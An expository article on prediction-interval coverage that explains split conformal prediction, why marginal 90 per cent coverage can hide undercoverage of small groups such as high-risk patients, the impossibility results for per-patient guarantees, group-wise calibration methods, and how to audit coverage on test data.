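# Conditional coverage of prediction intervals: how it is checked, and why average coverage is not the risk of a decision

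## What a 90 per cent prediction interval promises

A prediction interval is a range of values, computed for a new case, that should contain that case's outcome with a stated probability. Engineers attach such intervals to the predicted strength of a steel, and clinicians to the predicted course of a disease, because a single number doesn't show how far off it may be. The stated probability is called the nominal level and is written 1 − α, so a 90 per cent interval has α = 0.1. When the outcome is a category, the range becomes a list of categories, called a prediction set. An interval covers an outcome if the outcome falls inside it. Coverage is the probability that this happens, and undercoverage is coverage below the nominal level.

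*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a doctor who uses a new patient's age, family history and symptoms to predict that a drug should lower her blood pressure by 10 to 15 mmHg (millimetres of mercury). Suppose the doctor adds that this range is 90 per cent reliable. The patient will naturally take this to mean that the range has a nine in ten chance of being right for somebody like her. The standard guarantee is weaker. It requires only that nine in ten of the doctor's predictions be right across everyone who might come to the clinic. Barber and colleagues, who use 95 per cent intervals, point out that such a guarantee would still hold if the predictions for patients under 25 were always wrong, as long as those for older patients were right often enough to keep the overall rate at 95 per cent.

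### How split conformal prediction sets the width

The standard guarantee is easiest to see in split conformal prediction, a method that puts intervals around the output of any prediction model, however crude or complicated. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, a textbook, set out the procedure in four steps:

1. Divide the cases with known outcomes into two parts, and fit the model on the first part alone.
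2. For each of the n cases in the second part, the calibration data, compute a score: a number that grows as the outcome fits the model's prediction worse. The simplest score is the absolute error, the distance between the predicted and the actual value.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score q.
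4. For a new case, report the model's prediction plus or minus q.

Suppose the clinic keeps 19 past patients out of the model fitting. The model's absolute errors on them, sorted and in mmHg, are 0.4, 0.9, 1.1, 1.6, 2.0, 2.3, 2.7, 3.0, 3.4, 3.9, 4.1, 4.6, 5.2, 5.5, 6.1, 6.8, 7.7, 9.2 and 14.0. At the 90 per cent level k is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th smallest error is 9.2. A new patient with a predicted fall of 12 mmHg therefore gets an interval from 2.8 to 21.2, much wider than the doctor's 10 to 15. Every other patient gets an interval of the same width, centred on their own prediction. With fewer than nine calibration patients, k would exceed n and the interval would be infinitely long.

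The proof that this works assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration cases and the new case could come in any order without changing their joint probability. Independent draws from one population satisfy this, and so do charts pulled at random from a single filing cabinet. The new patient's score is not yet known, but under exchangeability it is equally likely to take any of the 20 positions when ranked with the 19 old scores (leaving ties aside). Her outcome lies inside the interval exactly when her score is no larger than 9.2, the 18th smallest of the old scores. This happens exactly when her score is among the 18 smallest of all 20, which has a probability of 18/20, or 90 per cent.

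For other numbers, the same argument gives a coverage of k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by at most 1/(n + 1). Ties can only raise the coverage. *Conformal prediction quantifies wearable cuffless blood pressure with certainty* relies on these bounds for readings from a wearable device. The third step uses n + 1 because the new patient must be counted too. With 20 calibration scores, 90 per cent are at or below the 18th smallest, but a new patient's score is at or below it with probability 18/21, or about 86 per cent. The rule therefore takes the 19th smallest, which gives a coverage of 19/21.

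The proof holds even for a poor model, whose large errors on the calibration patients make the intervals wide. But the model must not have been trained on those patients. A model usually fits its training cases better than new ones, so the calibration errors would be too small, and the new patient's error would no longer be equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks.

The 90 per cent is also an average over the calibration samples that could have been drawn. A clinic calibrates once, on 19 patients, and then uses the resulting 9.2 for years. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that for independent cases with untied scores, the long-run coverage from one such sample follows a Beta distribution, here with a mean of 90 per cent and a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. Roughly one clinic in twelve would cover fewer than 80 per cent of its future patients. With 999 calibration patients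 the standard deviation drops below one point, so more data reduces this particular weakness.

### Coverage for whom

Which patients the 90 per cent describes depends on the kind of coverage, not on the amount of data. The proof is about marginal coverage, which is the probability that the outcome falls inside the interval, averaged over all cases and over possible draws of the calibration data. The other kinds of coverage use the same probability but restrict the average to some of the cases.

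| Kind of coverage | Cases that count | What 90 per cent means at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | All cases | Of all the patients who come, nine in ten have an outcome inside their interval. |
| Feature-conditional | Cases with features X = x | Of patients with one exact profile of age, history and symptoms, nine in ten have an outcome inside their interval. |
| Group-conditional | Cases whose features fall in a given group | Of patients under 25, nine in ten have an outcome inside their interval. |
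| Class-conditional | Cases whose true category is y | Of patients who turn out not to respond to the drug, nine in ten had "no response" in their prediction set. |
| Selection-conditional | Cases that some rule has picked out | Of the patients the clinic calls back because their predicted falls were the ten smallest that week, nine in ten have an outcome inside their interval. |

The patient thought she was being promised feature-conditional coverage, often just called "conditional coverage", which is 90 per cent coverage among people with her profile. If it holds for every profile, it also holds for every group of profiles. When features vary continuously, no method can guarantee it with intervals of useful length without assumptions about the population.

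Class-conditional coverage is measured among cases with the same outcome, which nobody knows when the forecast is made. Feature-conditional coverage does not imply class-conditional coverage. Suppose 95 in 100 patients of every profile respond to a drug, and the clinic gives every patient the prediction set "response". The set is right 95 per cent of the time for each profile, but wrong for every patient who does not respond.

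Selection differs from ordinary grouping because whether a patient is included may depend on the other patients. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, give the example of a programme that assigns patients to categories of care to cut waiting times within a fixed budget and capacity, so that one patient's category depends on who else is in the queue. The rank argument also fails under selection. Once we know that the rule has picked this patient, she is no longer interchangeable with 19 calibration patients whom the same rule might have passed over, and her score may not be equally likely to take every position. This matters because the selected cases are usually the ones somebody is about to act on.

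### A thousand patients

Marginal coverage is the average of the conditional coverage in each group, weighted by group size. If 900 of 1,000 patients are routine and 100 are high-risk, and the intervals cover the outcomes of 846 routine patients (94 per cent) and 54 high-risk patients (54 per cent), then overall coverage is exactly 90 per cent. Checking only the overall figure would reveal nothing wrong. Yet a high-risk patient has a 46 per cent chance of an outcome outside the interval, compared with 6 per cent for a routine patient, and the high-risk tenth of patients accounts for 46 of the 100 misses.

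Such figures can arise even when the model's errors are normally distributed around zero in both groups. If every patient gets the earlier interval of plus or minus 9.2 mmHg, coverage is 94 per cent for routine patients when their errors have a standard deviation of 4.9 mmHg, and 54 per cent for high-risk patients when theirs have one of 12.5 mmHg. Reaching 90 per cent would take about plus or minus 8 mmHg for routine patients and 20.5 mmHg for high-risk ones, so the shared interval is slightly too wide for the routine majority and far too narrow for the high-risk minority. A larger calibration set drawn from the same mixture of patients would only estimate that shared width more precisely.

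If overall coverage is 1 − α and a group makes up a share π of the population, the group's coverage is lowest when every miss falls inside it. Its coverage is then 1 − α/π, or zero if that number is negative, so smaller groups can have lower coverage. With α = 0.1, a group that makes up half of the population must have coverage of at least 80 per cent. A group that makes up a tenth can have zero coverage, so 54 per cent is far from the worst case.

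Real clinical forecasts show the pattern in a milder form. In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) forecast markers of Alzheimer's disease one, two and four years after a patient's first visit, and counted a later visit as covered only if every marker lay inside its band. With 90 per cent bands calibrated on the whole population, marginal coverage was on target. In one of the two cohorts, coverage was 82.5 per cent for patients with severe symptoms on a standard dementia scale, but that is 33 of only 40 visits, three short of the target, and chance alone could explain the difference. The average over all the groups defined by genetic risk or disease severity is better evidence, with a shortfall of 6.1 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 3.3 to 8.9).

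### Intervals from other methods

These distinctions apply to prediction intervals from any method, not just conformal prediction. One can always ask how often an interval covers the outcome, and for whom. Other common methods often lack even the marginal guarantee.

A Bayesian model, which combines prior beliefs with data into a probability distribution for the new outcome, yields an interval that contains 90 per cent of that distribution. This probability is more specific than a conformal interval's because it refers to this patient, given her features and the data so far, but it is a probability according to the model. *The Interplay between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction* (2025) reports the critics' objection that such intervals can easily cover too little or too much unless the model is correctly specified, which one can rarely ensure in practice. *Position* (2025), a paper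 on the limits of Bayesian uncertainty estimates, simulates a model that lacks a variable influencing the outcome. Ordinary Bayesian intervals missed the 90 per cent target. A calibrated version reached it when the missing variable had a modest effect. When the effect was three times as large, the calibrated version also fell short, though by less than the ordinary intervals and largely for numerical reasons.

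Quantile regression estimates the two ends of the interval directly, for example the values that 5 and 95 per cent of similar patients would fall below. If these estimates are wrong, the coverage will be wrong too. The bootstrap refits the model on many resampled copies of the data and builds the interval from the spread of the resulting predictions. It is still widely used, although *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) notes that no theory guarantees its coverage in finite samples.

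A test on steel gives an idea of the size of the errors. *Distribution-Free Conformal Prediction for Steel Fatigue Strength* (2026) compared seven ways of building 90 per cent intervals, averaging over 50 random seeds. Four of them came out as follows:

| Method | Share of test samples covered |
|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 65.0 per cent |
| Quantile regression | 76.5 per cent |
| Gaussian process (a Bayesian model) | 88.7 per cent |
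| Split conformal prediction | 91.8 per cent |

The bootstrap did badly because the spread between refitted models reflects uncertainty about the average strength of a given kind of steel, but not how much individual specimens vary around that average. Quantile regression undercovered even though its intervals were more than three times as wide as the bootstrap's, so width alone does not show that an interval has adequate coverage.

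A ranking of methods on one data set may not hold on another. In *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems*, Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2021) compared Bayesian, ensemble, direct-interval and conformal methods on benchmark data from several fields. Results varied widely between data sets, which they attributed to violated assumptions. They recommend a conformal step as a general fix for poorly calibrated methods. For example, one can score the calibration cases by their distance from the quantile-regression interval, then widen or shrink all the intervals by the resulting q. The adjusted intervals still vary in width and so may suit high-risk patients better, but the guarantee they gain is again marginal.

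### Kinds of evidence

A clinic cannot work out the 54 per cent from its overall figure, and the methods for finding it differ in what they can establish. A proof holds for every population that meets its assumptions, but it does not measure how far a particular clinic falls short. Checks on test data do measure this, though less precisely for smaller groups. In a simulation, the researcher defines the population and so knows the true coverage for every profile, but real patients may not resemble the simulated ones. Audits of stored data use real patients from the past. Researchers also break one assumption on purpose, for example by changing the population or corrupting the calibration data, which isolates a cause but does not show how often it occurs. Records of live forecasts are closer to ordinary use, because the intervals were issued before the outcomes were known, but several things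 may have gone wrong at once. Other experiments compare the decisions people make with and without intervals. Even a correct coverage figure for high-risk patients does not settle what the doctor should do, because the risk of a decision also depends on the consequences of each miss.

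## What can and cannot be proved about coverage for a person or a group

The patient who heard that a range was 90 per cent reliable took this to be the chance that it was right for her, given her age, family history and symptoms. Statisticians have looked for a method that would make this true on the same terms as the marginal guarantee, which holds with a limited number of calibration cases and in every possible population. No useful method gives every patient such a "distribution-free" guarantee, meaning one that assumes nothing about the population. Distribution-free guarantees exist for groups, and the extra width or data they require depends mostly on whether someone names the groups beforehand.

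### Every single patient

Vovk, in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012), and Lei and Wasserman, in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012), proved a limit on coverage at individual feature values. Suppose a method covers the outcome with probability at least 1 − α at almost every feature value x, whatever the population. If single values of x have probability zero, as they do when a feature varies continuously, then at almost every x the interval is infinitely long with probability at least 1 − α. At the 90 per cent level, on average, at least nine calibration samples in ten lead to an infinite interval, so the expected length is infinite. When the outcome is a category, Vovk shows that the prediction set must include each possible category, however implausible, with probability at least 1 − α. With ten possible diagnoses, the set would contain at least nine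 of them on average at the 90 per cent level.

Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that the theorem applies to every population with continuous features. A method that promises coverage even in strange populations therefore cannot avoid infinite intervals in well-behaved ones.

The proof works by adding a very rare kind of patient. For a clinic with 1,000 calibration patients and a new patient with profile x, we can choose any outcome y, even an impossible fall of 500 mmHg.

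1. Imagine a second population that matches the first, except that one person in ten million has exactly the profile x and the outcome y. In this population x has a positive probability, and practically everyone with that profile has the outcome y. A method that keeps its promise here must include y in the interval for x at least 90 per cent of the time.
2. A sample of 1,000 from the second population contains none of the added people with probability of at least 99.99 per cent. It then looks just like a sample from the first population.
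3. The method can't tell which population it is in, so in the first one too it must include y at least 89.99 per cent of the time. Making the added people rarer still brings this up to 90 per cent.

Since y was arbitrary, the interval must include each conceivable outcome with probability 90 per cent. So it leaves out, on average, at most a tenth of any stretch of the number line, however long. But a finite interval leaves out nearly all of a long enough stretch, so the interval can be finite at most a tenth of the time.

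A method that ignores the data does equally well if it returns the whole number line nine times in ten and nothing otherwise. It satisfies the guarantee for every patient, and by the theorem, no method with that guarantee can be more informative.

Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, reach the same conclusion with a shorter proof. They change the distribution of outcomes only at the single profile x. A sample almost surely contains nobody with that exact profile, so no statistical test can detect the change. Their result also applies to outcomes with a limited range. On a symptom scale from 0 to 100, for example, the prediction set would have to take up at least 90 points on average.

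The same paper includes a case in which individual coverage is easy. If outcomes follow a straight-line function of the features plus normal errors of constant spread, the textbook least-squares interval has exactly 90 per cent coverage at every profile. Under that model, patients with quite different profiles provide information about the new one, which the distribution-free setting doesn't allow. The obstacle to individual coverage is therefore the lack of assumptions. A clinic that accepts the linear model gets a guarantee for each patient, but the guarantee fails if the model is wrong. Lei and Wasserman's bands are a compromise that keeps the marginal guarantee for any sample size and approaches conditional coverage only as the sample grows.

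Real records are never strictly continuous, since clinics write down ages in years and symptoms as yes or no. Vovk notes that when a profile has positive probability, one can calibrate using only past patients with that profile. This seldom helps, because twenty yes-or-no symptoms make more than a million profiles, and each profile needs at least nine past patients for a 90 per cent interval.

### Every group above a minimum size

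The marginal guarantee alone allows every miss to fall inside one group, so the miss rate in a group with population share π is bounded only by α/π (or 1, if that is smaller).

Barber and colleagues asked for coverage of at least 1 − α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. Intervals that miss at most a share αδ of all cases meet this requirement, because even if every miss falls in one group of share δ, the miss rate there is at most αδ/δ = α. For example, calibrating at 99 per cent overall is enough to cover every group of a tenth or more of the population at 90 per cent.

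Consider again the clinic with 900 routine and 100 high-risk patients, whose errors have standard deviations of 4.9 and 12.5 mmHg. Using a single width with 99 per cent average coverage widens everybody's interval from plus or minus 9 mmHg to about plus or minus 21. High-risk patients now get 90 per cent coverage, but routine patients, who needed about plus or minus 8 mmHg, get intervals more than twice that wide. Barber and colleagues find this solution unsatisfactory because it makes the intervals so wide. Angelopoulos and colleagues call it trivial because it does not identify which patients are hard to predict.

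The main theorem of Barber and colleagues is that no method does essentially better. Write L(p) for the shortest average length with which somebody who knew the population perfectly could achieve coverage p. If features are continuous, any method that keeps the promise for all groups of share δ has an expected length of at least

min over c between 0 and 1 of [(1 − α)/(1 − cα)] × L(1 − cαδ).

The number c allows for methods that sometimes return an empty interval by design. With c = 1 the expression is L(1 − αδ), the length of an ideal interval calibrated at the stricter level. Suppose errors are normal with the same spread for every patient. A 90 per cent interval then extends 1.64 standard deviations each way, while the theorem requires 2.58 for groups down to a tenth of the population, which is 57 per cent wider. For groups down to one per cent, the interval must be about twice as wide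 as the 90 per cent interval. In this population the 90 per cent interval already had the right coverage for each patient, so the extra width is needed only to guarantee coverage in other possible populations.

The proof in Angelopoulos and colleagues' textbook shows why coverage is nearly as hard to guarantee for large groups as for single patients. It replaces the population with a very long list of people drawn from it, say a billion. A sample of 1,000 from the list contains the same person twice only about once in 2,000 tries, so it is practically indistinguishable from a sample of the real population. But on the list each profile belongs to one person, with one outcome. The tenth of people with the largest prediction errors therefore counts as a group defined by features, and the method has to cover 90 per cent of them. An interval with one width for everybody misses the people with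 the largest errors first. If it misses at most a tenth of this group, it misses at most one per cent of everyone, so it must again cover at least 99 per cent of the population.

No clinic would pick out that group, because its members have nothing in common except that the model predicted them badly. The guarantee is hard to meet because it must hold for every group, yet Barber and colleagues remark that a patient would hardly care about coverage in an arbitrary collection of people unlike her.

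### The luck of the calibration draw

A clinic's actual coverage can also differ from 90 per cent because it depends on the one calibration sample the clinic happens to draw. Across possible samples, this coverage follows a Beta distribution.

To see where this distribution comes from, replace each score by its percentile in the whole population. These percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the scores looked like. An interval whose width comes from the k-th smallest score covers exactly the cases with smaller or equal scores, so its coverage is that score's percentile. And the k-th smallest of n evenly distributed random numbers has a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. At the 90 per cent level this gives:

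| Calibration cases | Average coverage | Standard deviation | Samples that give coverage below 88 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.1 per cent | 3.0 points | 23 per cent |
| 1,000 | 90.0 per cent | 0.9 points | 2 per cent |

A clinic can guard against an unlucky draw of calibration cases by using a slightly larger score as its cutoff, and it can work out how much larger from the binomial condition in Vovk's paper. To be 95 per cent sure that its long-run coverage is at least 90 per cent, it would use the 96th smallest of 100 scores instead of the 91st, or the 916th of 1,000 instead of the 901st. With 1,000 cases, the change widens the intervals only a little.

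Duchi (2025), in *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Split-Conformal Prediction*, proves that, with high probability, the coverage from a single sample falls short of 1 − α by at most a multiple of √(α(1 − α)/n). For 1,000 cases at the 90 per cent level, the square root is 0.95 percentage points, the same as the standard deviation of the Beta distribution. An older bound in Vovk's paper does not become tighter when α is small. With 1,000 cases, it allows a shortfall of 3.9 points at 95 per cent confidence, while the exact calculation gives about 1.6. The Beta distribution makes both bounds unnecessary for a single width, but Duchi's argument also extends to groups, which have no such simple formula.

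This kind of luck raises or lowers coverage for all patients together, so it can't explain the gap between routine and high-risk patients.

### Groups named in advance

Most of the difficulty goes away once the groups are specified. Vovk's remedy is group-wise calibration, also called Mondrian conformal prediction, which runs split conformal prediction separately in each group. The width of a high-risk patient's interval then depends only on past high-risk patients. His example is a predictor that errs 5 per cent of the time overall, but 10 per cent for men and never for women. He observes that neither sex would be happy with 5 per cent as the stated error rate.

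The rank argument also applies within each group. If every order of the cases is equally likely, the same is true of the cases within a group, so the new patient's score is equally likely to take any rank among them. Coverage is therefore at least 1 − α in every group, whatever the population. The prediction model can still use training data from all groups, because only the calibration data need to be split.

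At the clinic, group-wise calibration gives routine patients intervals of about plus or minus 8 mmHg and high-risk patients about plus or minus 21. The average is plus or minus 9.3, barely wider than the 9.2 that every patient had before. The method mostly narrows intervals that were too wide and widens those that were too narrow, so its main drawback is that it needs more data, because each group has to be calibrated on its own cases.

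The rule for the width is the same as before, and so is the average coverage of k/(m + 1), except that m now counts only the calibration cases in the group. For small groups this produces an odd pattern:

| Calibration cases in the group | Score that sets the width | Average coverage | Standard deviation between samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | none (the interval is infinite) | 100 per cent | 0 points |
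| 9 | largest | 90.0 per cent | 9.0 points |
| 18 | largest | 94.7 per cent | 5.0 points |
| 19 | second largest | 90.0 per cent | 6.5 points |
| 50 | fifth largest | 90.2 per cent | 4.1 points |
| 100 | tenth largest | 90.1 per cent | 3.0 points |

Below ⌈1/α⌉ − 1 cases, which is 9 at the 90 per cent level and 19 at the 95 per cent level, the rule requires a score that doesn't exist, and the only valid interval is infinite. At the 90 per cent level, with 9 to 18 cases, the patient with the largest error determines the width for the entire group. Average coverage rises as more patients join, then drops back to 90 per cent at the nineteenth, when the second largest score determines the width instead. Software that replaces the missing score with the largest available one without warning would give a finite interval for a group of five, but its average coverage would be 5/6, or 83 per cent.

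The amount of calibration data needed grows quickly as groups get finer. Five age bands, two sexes and four grades of severity make 40 groups. If patients are spread evenly across them, this takes at least 360 calibration patients, and 4,000 to bring the standard deviation of coverage in each group down to three percentage points. Lei and Wasserman describe the same trade-off with small cells of the feature space. As the cells shrink, coverage within cells comes closer to coverage for each patient, but each cell holds fewer cases.

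Even in a group with many calibration patients, 90 per cent coverage is an average over the group's members. The α/π bound therefore applies again inside the group, and the intervals can miss every time for a tenth of the high-risk patients. The groups also have to be fixed without looking at the calibration outcomes. If a clinic searches its calibration data for badly covered patients and then defines them as a group, it loses the exchangeability that the proof depends on.

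The groups can depend on the outcome as well as the features, which gives class-conditional coverage. The new patient's class is unknown, so the method tries each class and compares her score for it with the scores of past patients who belonged to it. A class stays in the prediction set unless her score for it is too large. If a rare disease has fewer than nine calibration cases, it appears in every patient's 90 per cent set. Vovk adds that the coverage level can differ between classes. A spam filter does more harm by discarding a real message than by letting an advertisement through, so its owner may want a higher level for real messages.

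### Overlapping groups and other weightings

Group-wise calibration puts each patient in one group, but a patient can be both under 25 and high-risk. Calibrating on each combination of groups works as long as each combination has enough cases. Barber and colleagues proposed computing the width for every group in a chosen collection and giving each patient the largest width among the groups she belongs to. With a small correction to the ranks, this guarantees coverage in all the groups.

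Whether the widths stay reasonable depends on how rich the collection of groups is. Barber and colleagues measure richness by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of points that the collection can separate in every possible way. For groups of the form "everyone within some distance of a given profile", the dimension is one more than the number of features. They prove that if the dimension is small compared with δn/(log n)², the widths are close to the best that this kind of rule could achieve with full knowledge of the population. For groups that make up a tenth of the population, that quantity is about 2 with 1,000 calibration cases and about 75 with 100,000. Twenty features give a dimension of 21, so the theorem gives a clinic of ordinary size little assurance that its widths will be close to the best achievable.

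Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, criticise the largest-width rule as sometimes impossible to compute and often far too wide. They start from an equivalence. Coverage is exactly 1 − α at every profile if and only if

E[f(X) × (1{outcome covered} − (1 − α))] = 0

for every function f of the features, where the indicator 1{…} equals 1 if the interval covers the outcome and 0 if not. One can think of f as a set of weights on patients. The equation then means that the weighted miss rate is α under any weighting. Asking for all weightings leads back to the impossibility theorem, so they ask for the equation only within a class of functions that the user picks. If the class contains only constants, this is marginal coverage. If it contains an indicator for each of several groups, it is coverage in each group, and the groups may overlap. Weights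 can also describe a clinic whose mix of patients has changed, so the guarantee extends to any change of mix within the class.

The method replaces the single threshold q with one that depends on the features. It fits this threshold by quantile regression of the calibration scores on the chosen functions, with the new patient included under a trial outcome. The trial outcome belongs in the prediction set if its score is at or below the fitted threshold. A dual form of the calculation avoids refitting for every possible outcome.

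If the procedure includes a small random element, coverage in each group is exactly 1 − α. Without it, coverage is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by at most the number of groups divided by (n + 1)π, where n is the number of calibration cases and π is the group's share of the population. With ten groups, a group share of a tenth and 1,000 calibration cases, the maximum excess is almost ten points, so coverage could be nearly 100 per cent when the target is 90. With 10,000 cases, the maximum excess falls to one point. For very flexible, infinite-dimensional classes, Gibbs and colleagues provide an estimate of the coverage the user will get instead of a guarantee of 1 − α.

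This guarantee also averages over calibration samples, and here the variation in coverage from sample to sample is harder to control. The method is a form of full conformal prediction, which includes the new case in the fit. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct an artificial score with which a full conformal method covers no future cases for roughly one in ten large samples. Nobody would choose that score in practice, but it shows that the Beta distribution of coverage applies only to split conformal prediction.

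Duchi analyses a cheaper variant that fits the threshold once, without the new patient. Its guarantee applies to the sample in hand, but only approximately. With d groups, the miss rate in a group of share π exceeds α by at most an unspecified constant times

√((α/π) × (d log n)/n),

plus a term that shrinks faster as n grows. Duchi also shows that, apart from logarithmic factors, no method that sets thresholds on the scores can improve on this rate. As a number for a particular clinic it is less useful. For ten groups, a share of a tenth and 1,000 cases, the root alone is 26 percentage points, and for 100,000 cases it is 3.4. The user has to choose between exact coverage on average over samples and approximate coverage for the sample actually drawn.

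### Limits on unevenness

A clinic may not know which groups matter. Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, treat the miss rate as a function of the patient's features and limit the function's overall size, measured by its L^k norm. This norm raises the miss rate at each profile to the power k, averages over patients, and takes the k-th root. With k = 1 it is the ordinary average. With k = 2, their main case, it is the root mean square, which for a given average is larger when misses are concentrated in certain profiles.

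Suppose prediction intervals always miss for one tenth of patients and never miss for the rest. The average miss rate is 10 per cent, but the root mean square of the patients' miss rates is about 32 per cent. If the root mean square may be at most α = 10 per cent, intervals can always miss for at most α², or 1 per cent, of patients, rather than the 10 per cent that the same limit on the average would allow.

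Lee and Ren control a smoothed version of the miss rate, for example an average over patients with similar features, rather than the miss rate at each exact profile. Their guarantee holds exactly with a finite sample from any population. Because the miss rate is averaged, it can be low even when the intervals often miss for a small group of patients, as long as they rarely miss for similar patients. The user chooses how similar the patients in each average must be.

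The table shows what each guarantee would mean for the clinic's two groups. It assumes normal errors, as before, a large calibration set, and smoothing that doesn't mix the two groups. Except in the last row, everyone gets an interval of the same width.

| Guarantee | Half-width, routine | Half-width, high-risk | Coverage, routine | Coverage, high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent on average | 9 mmHg | 9 mmHg | 94 per cent | 54 per cent |
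| Root-mean-square miss rate of 10 per cent | 13 mmHg | 13 mmHg | 99 per cent | 69 per cent |
| 90 per cent in every group of a tenth or more | 21 mmHg | 21 mmHg | over 99.9 per cent | 90 per cent |
| 90 per cent in each of the two named groups | 8 mmHg | 21 mmHg | 90 per cent | 90 per cent |

The limit on unevenness helps high-risk patients without anyone having to identify them, but their coverage is still 21 points short. Identifying them helps far more. Lee and Ren report from their experiments that, in populations where coverage is already even, the limit produces sets about as wide as those from ordinary conformal prediction.

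### The size of the gap

The coverages in that table follow from two invented standard deviations. At a real clinic with 90 per cent coverage overall, the high-risk tenth could have any coverage from zero to 100 per cent, and none of these theorems gives a reason to expect one value over another. For example, Zhong and colleagues measured a shortfall of 6.1 points in forecasts of Alzheimer's disease, which is far smaller than the worst case, but nobody could have predicted it from a proof.

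Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, tries to narrow the range with a measurement. Without a measurement, the α/π bound still implies that, for any share δ, all but a share δ of cases have coverage of at least 1 − α/δ conditional on their profile. At the 90 per cent level, four fifths of patients have at least 50 per cent coverage. For nine tenths of patients the bound is zero, so it doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem.

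A second bound uses V, the variance of conditional coverage between patients. All but a share δ of them have coverage of at least

1 − α − √(V(1 − δ)/δ).

If conditional coverage has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, its variance V is 0.01, and nine tenths of patients have at least 60 per cent coverage. This bound is better than zero, but using it requires knowing V.

Colombo estimates V by counting how many of each case's nearest neighbours the intervals cover. On four public data sets, with 95 per cent intervals, the estimates lie between 0.007 and 0.015. But the number of neighbours is only the logarithm of the sample size, which is five for a few hundred cases. With five neighbours, chance alone would produce a variance of about 0.0095 even if true coverage were exactly 95 per cent everywhere. The estimates therefore can't be used to tell uniform coverage from moderately uneven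 coverage.

Colombo's full bound includes an allowance for such errors. With 1,000 evaluation cases, 95 per cent confidence and V estimated at 0.01, the sample-size part of the allowance alone makes the bound for nine tenths of patients uninformative. Counting outcomes in a named group is more direct. If true coverage among high-risk patients is 54 per cent, 100 of them with known outcomes are enough to estimate it to within about ten percentage points.

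## How coverage is checked on test data

Counting hits and misses in a named group requires no assumption about how coverage varies between patients. The count can still mislead if somebody picks the cases or the groups badly, so the order of the steps matters. At the clinic they would be:

1. Freeze the intervals. The fitted model, the score and the half-width of 9.2 mmHg stay fixed throughout the check.
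2. Collect patients with known outcomes who took no part in training or calibration.
3. For each patient, record the width of the interval and whether the outcome fell inside it (a hit) or outside (a miss).
4. Fix the groups in advance, before anyone looks at the hits and misses.
5. For each group, tabulate the number of patients, the coverage, the average width and a confidence interval for the coverage.

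The clinic can't check coverage on its calibration patients, because it set the interval width to cover exactly 18 of those 19. Coverage among them is 95 per cent however well the intervals cover future patients. The table should include the width because any method can raise its coverage by widening its intervals.

Suppose the clinic collects 200 routine and 50 high-risk patients:

| Group | Patients | Hits | Coverage | Half-width | 95 per cent confidence interval |
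|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 200 | 188 | 94 per cent | 9.2 mmHg | 90 to 97 per cent |
| High-risk | 50 | 27 | 54 per cent | 9.2 mmHg | 39 to 68 per cent |

The last column uses the exact binomial method. It gives the range of true coverage values for which a count at least as high as the observed one, and a count at least as low, would each have a probability of at least 2.5 per cent.

High-risk patients make up a fifth of this test set but only a tenth of the clinic's population, so the raw figure of 86 per cent (215 hits in 250) is a poor estimate of marginal coverage. Weighting the groups by their true shares gives 90 per cent. Oversampling the small group is still sensible. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023) show in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* that measuring a difference between two groups takes the fewest samples when each group is sampled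 in proportion to the standard deviation of the quantity measured. For coverage c, that standard deviation is √(c(1 − c)), or 0.24 for routine and 0.50 for high-risk patients, so about two thirds of the test patients should be high-risk.

The binomial calculation assumes that cases are independent. If 200 test cases are four visits by each of 50 patients, and the intervals for a patient's visits tend to all cover the outcome or all miss it, the 200 cases may provide little more information than 50 independent ones. The clinic should then calculate its confidence interval by resampling whole patients rather than visits. Misses that cluster in time also violate the independence assumption and need separate tests.

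### Overall coverage

Coverage over all patients together can be used to check whether the software works. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends pooling the calibration and test cases, splitting them at random, recalibrating on one part and computing coverage on the other. After at least 100 such splits, the average coverage should be close to 90 per cent, and a clear departure suggests a programming error.

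The clinic also wants to know how often its own frozen intervals will be right. Suppose it calibrated them on 1,000 patients with a 90 per cent target and finds 88.5 per cent coverage on 10,000 test patients. The shortfall is not evidence of a bug, because coverage varies with which patients are used for calibration, with a standard deviation of 0.95 percentage points. But the confidence interval for the frozen intervals' coverage of future patients runs from 87.9 to 89.1 per cent, which is below the target.

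Repeated splitting can't replace a larger test set, because a hundred random splits of the same 250 patients add no new patients to any group.

### How many cases a group needs

If the prediction intervals contain the outcome for 41 of 50 patients under 25, coverage in that group is 82 per cent, with a confidence interval from 69 to 91 per cent, so the true coverage could still be 90 per cent. With 164 of 200 patients, coverage is again 82 per cent, but the confidence interval runs from 76 to 87 per cent and excludes 90 per cent.

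To plan a check, one can work out how many cases would reveal a given shortfall. Write c₀ for the nominal level and c₁ for the true coverage in the group. The number of cases needed is about

n = (1.96√(c₀(1 − c₀)) + 0.84√(c₁(1 − c₁)))² / (c₀ − c₁)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, and the 0.84 to a power of 80 per cent, meaning that the test detects the shortfall four times in five. For a nominal level of 90 per cent this gives:

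| True coverage in the group | Test cases needed in the group |
|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 86 |
| 85 per cent | 316 |
| 88 per cent | 1,856 |

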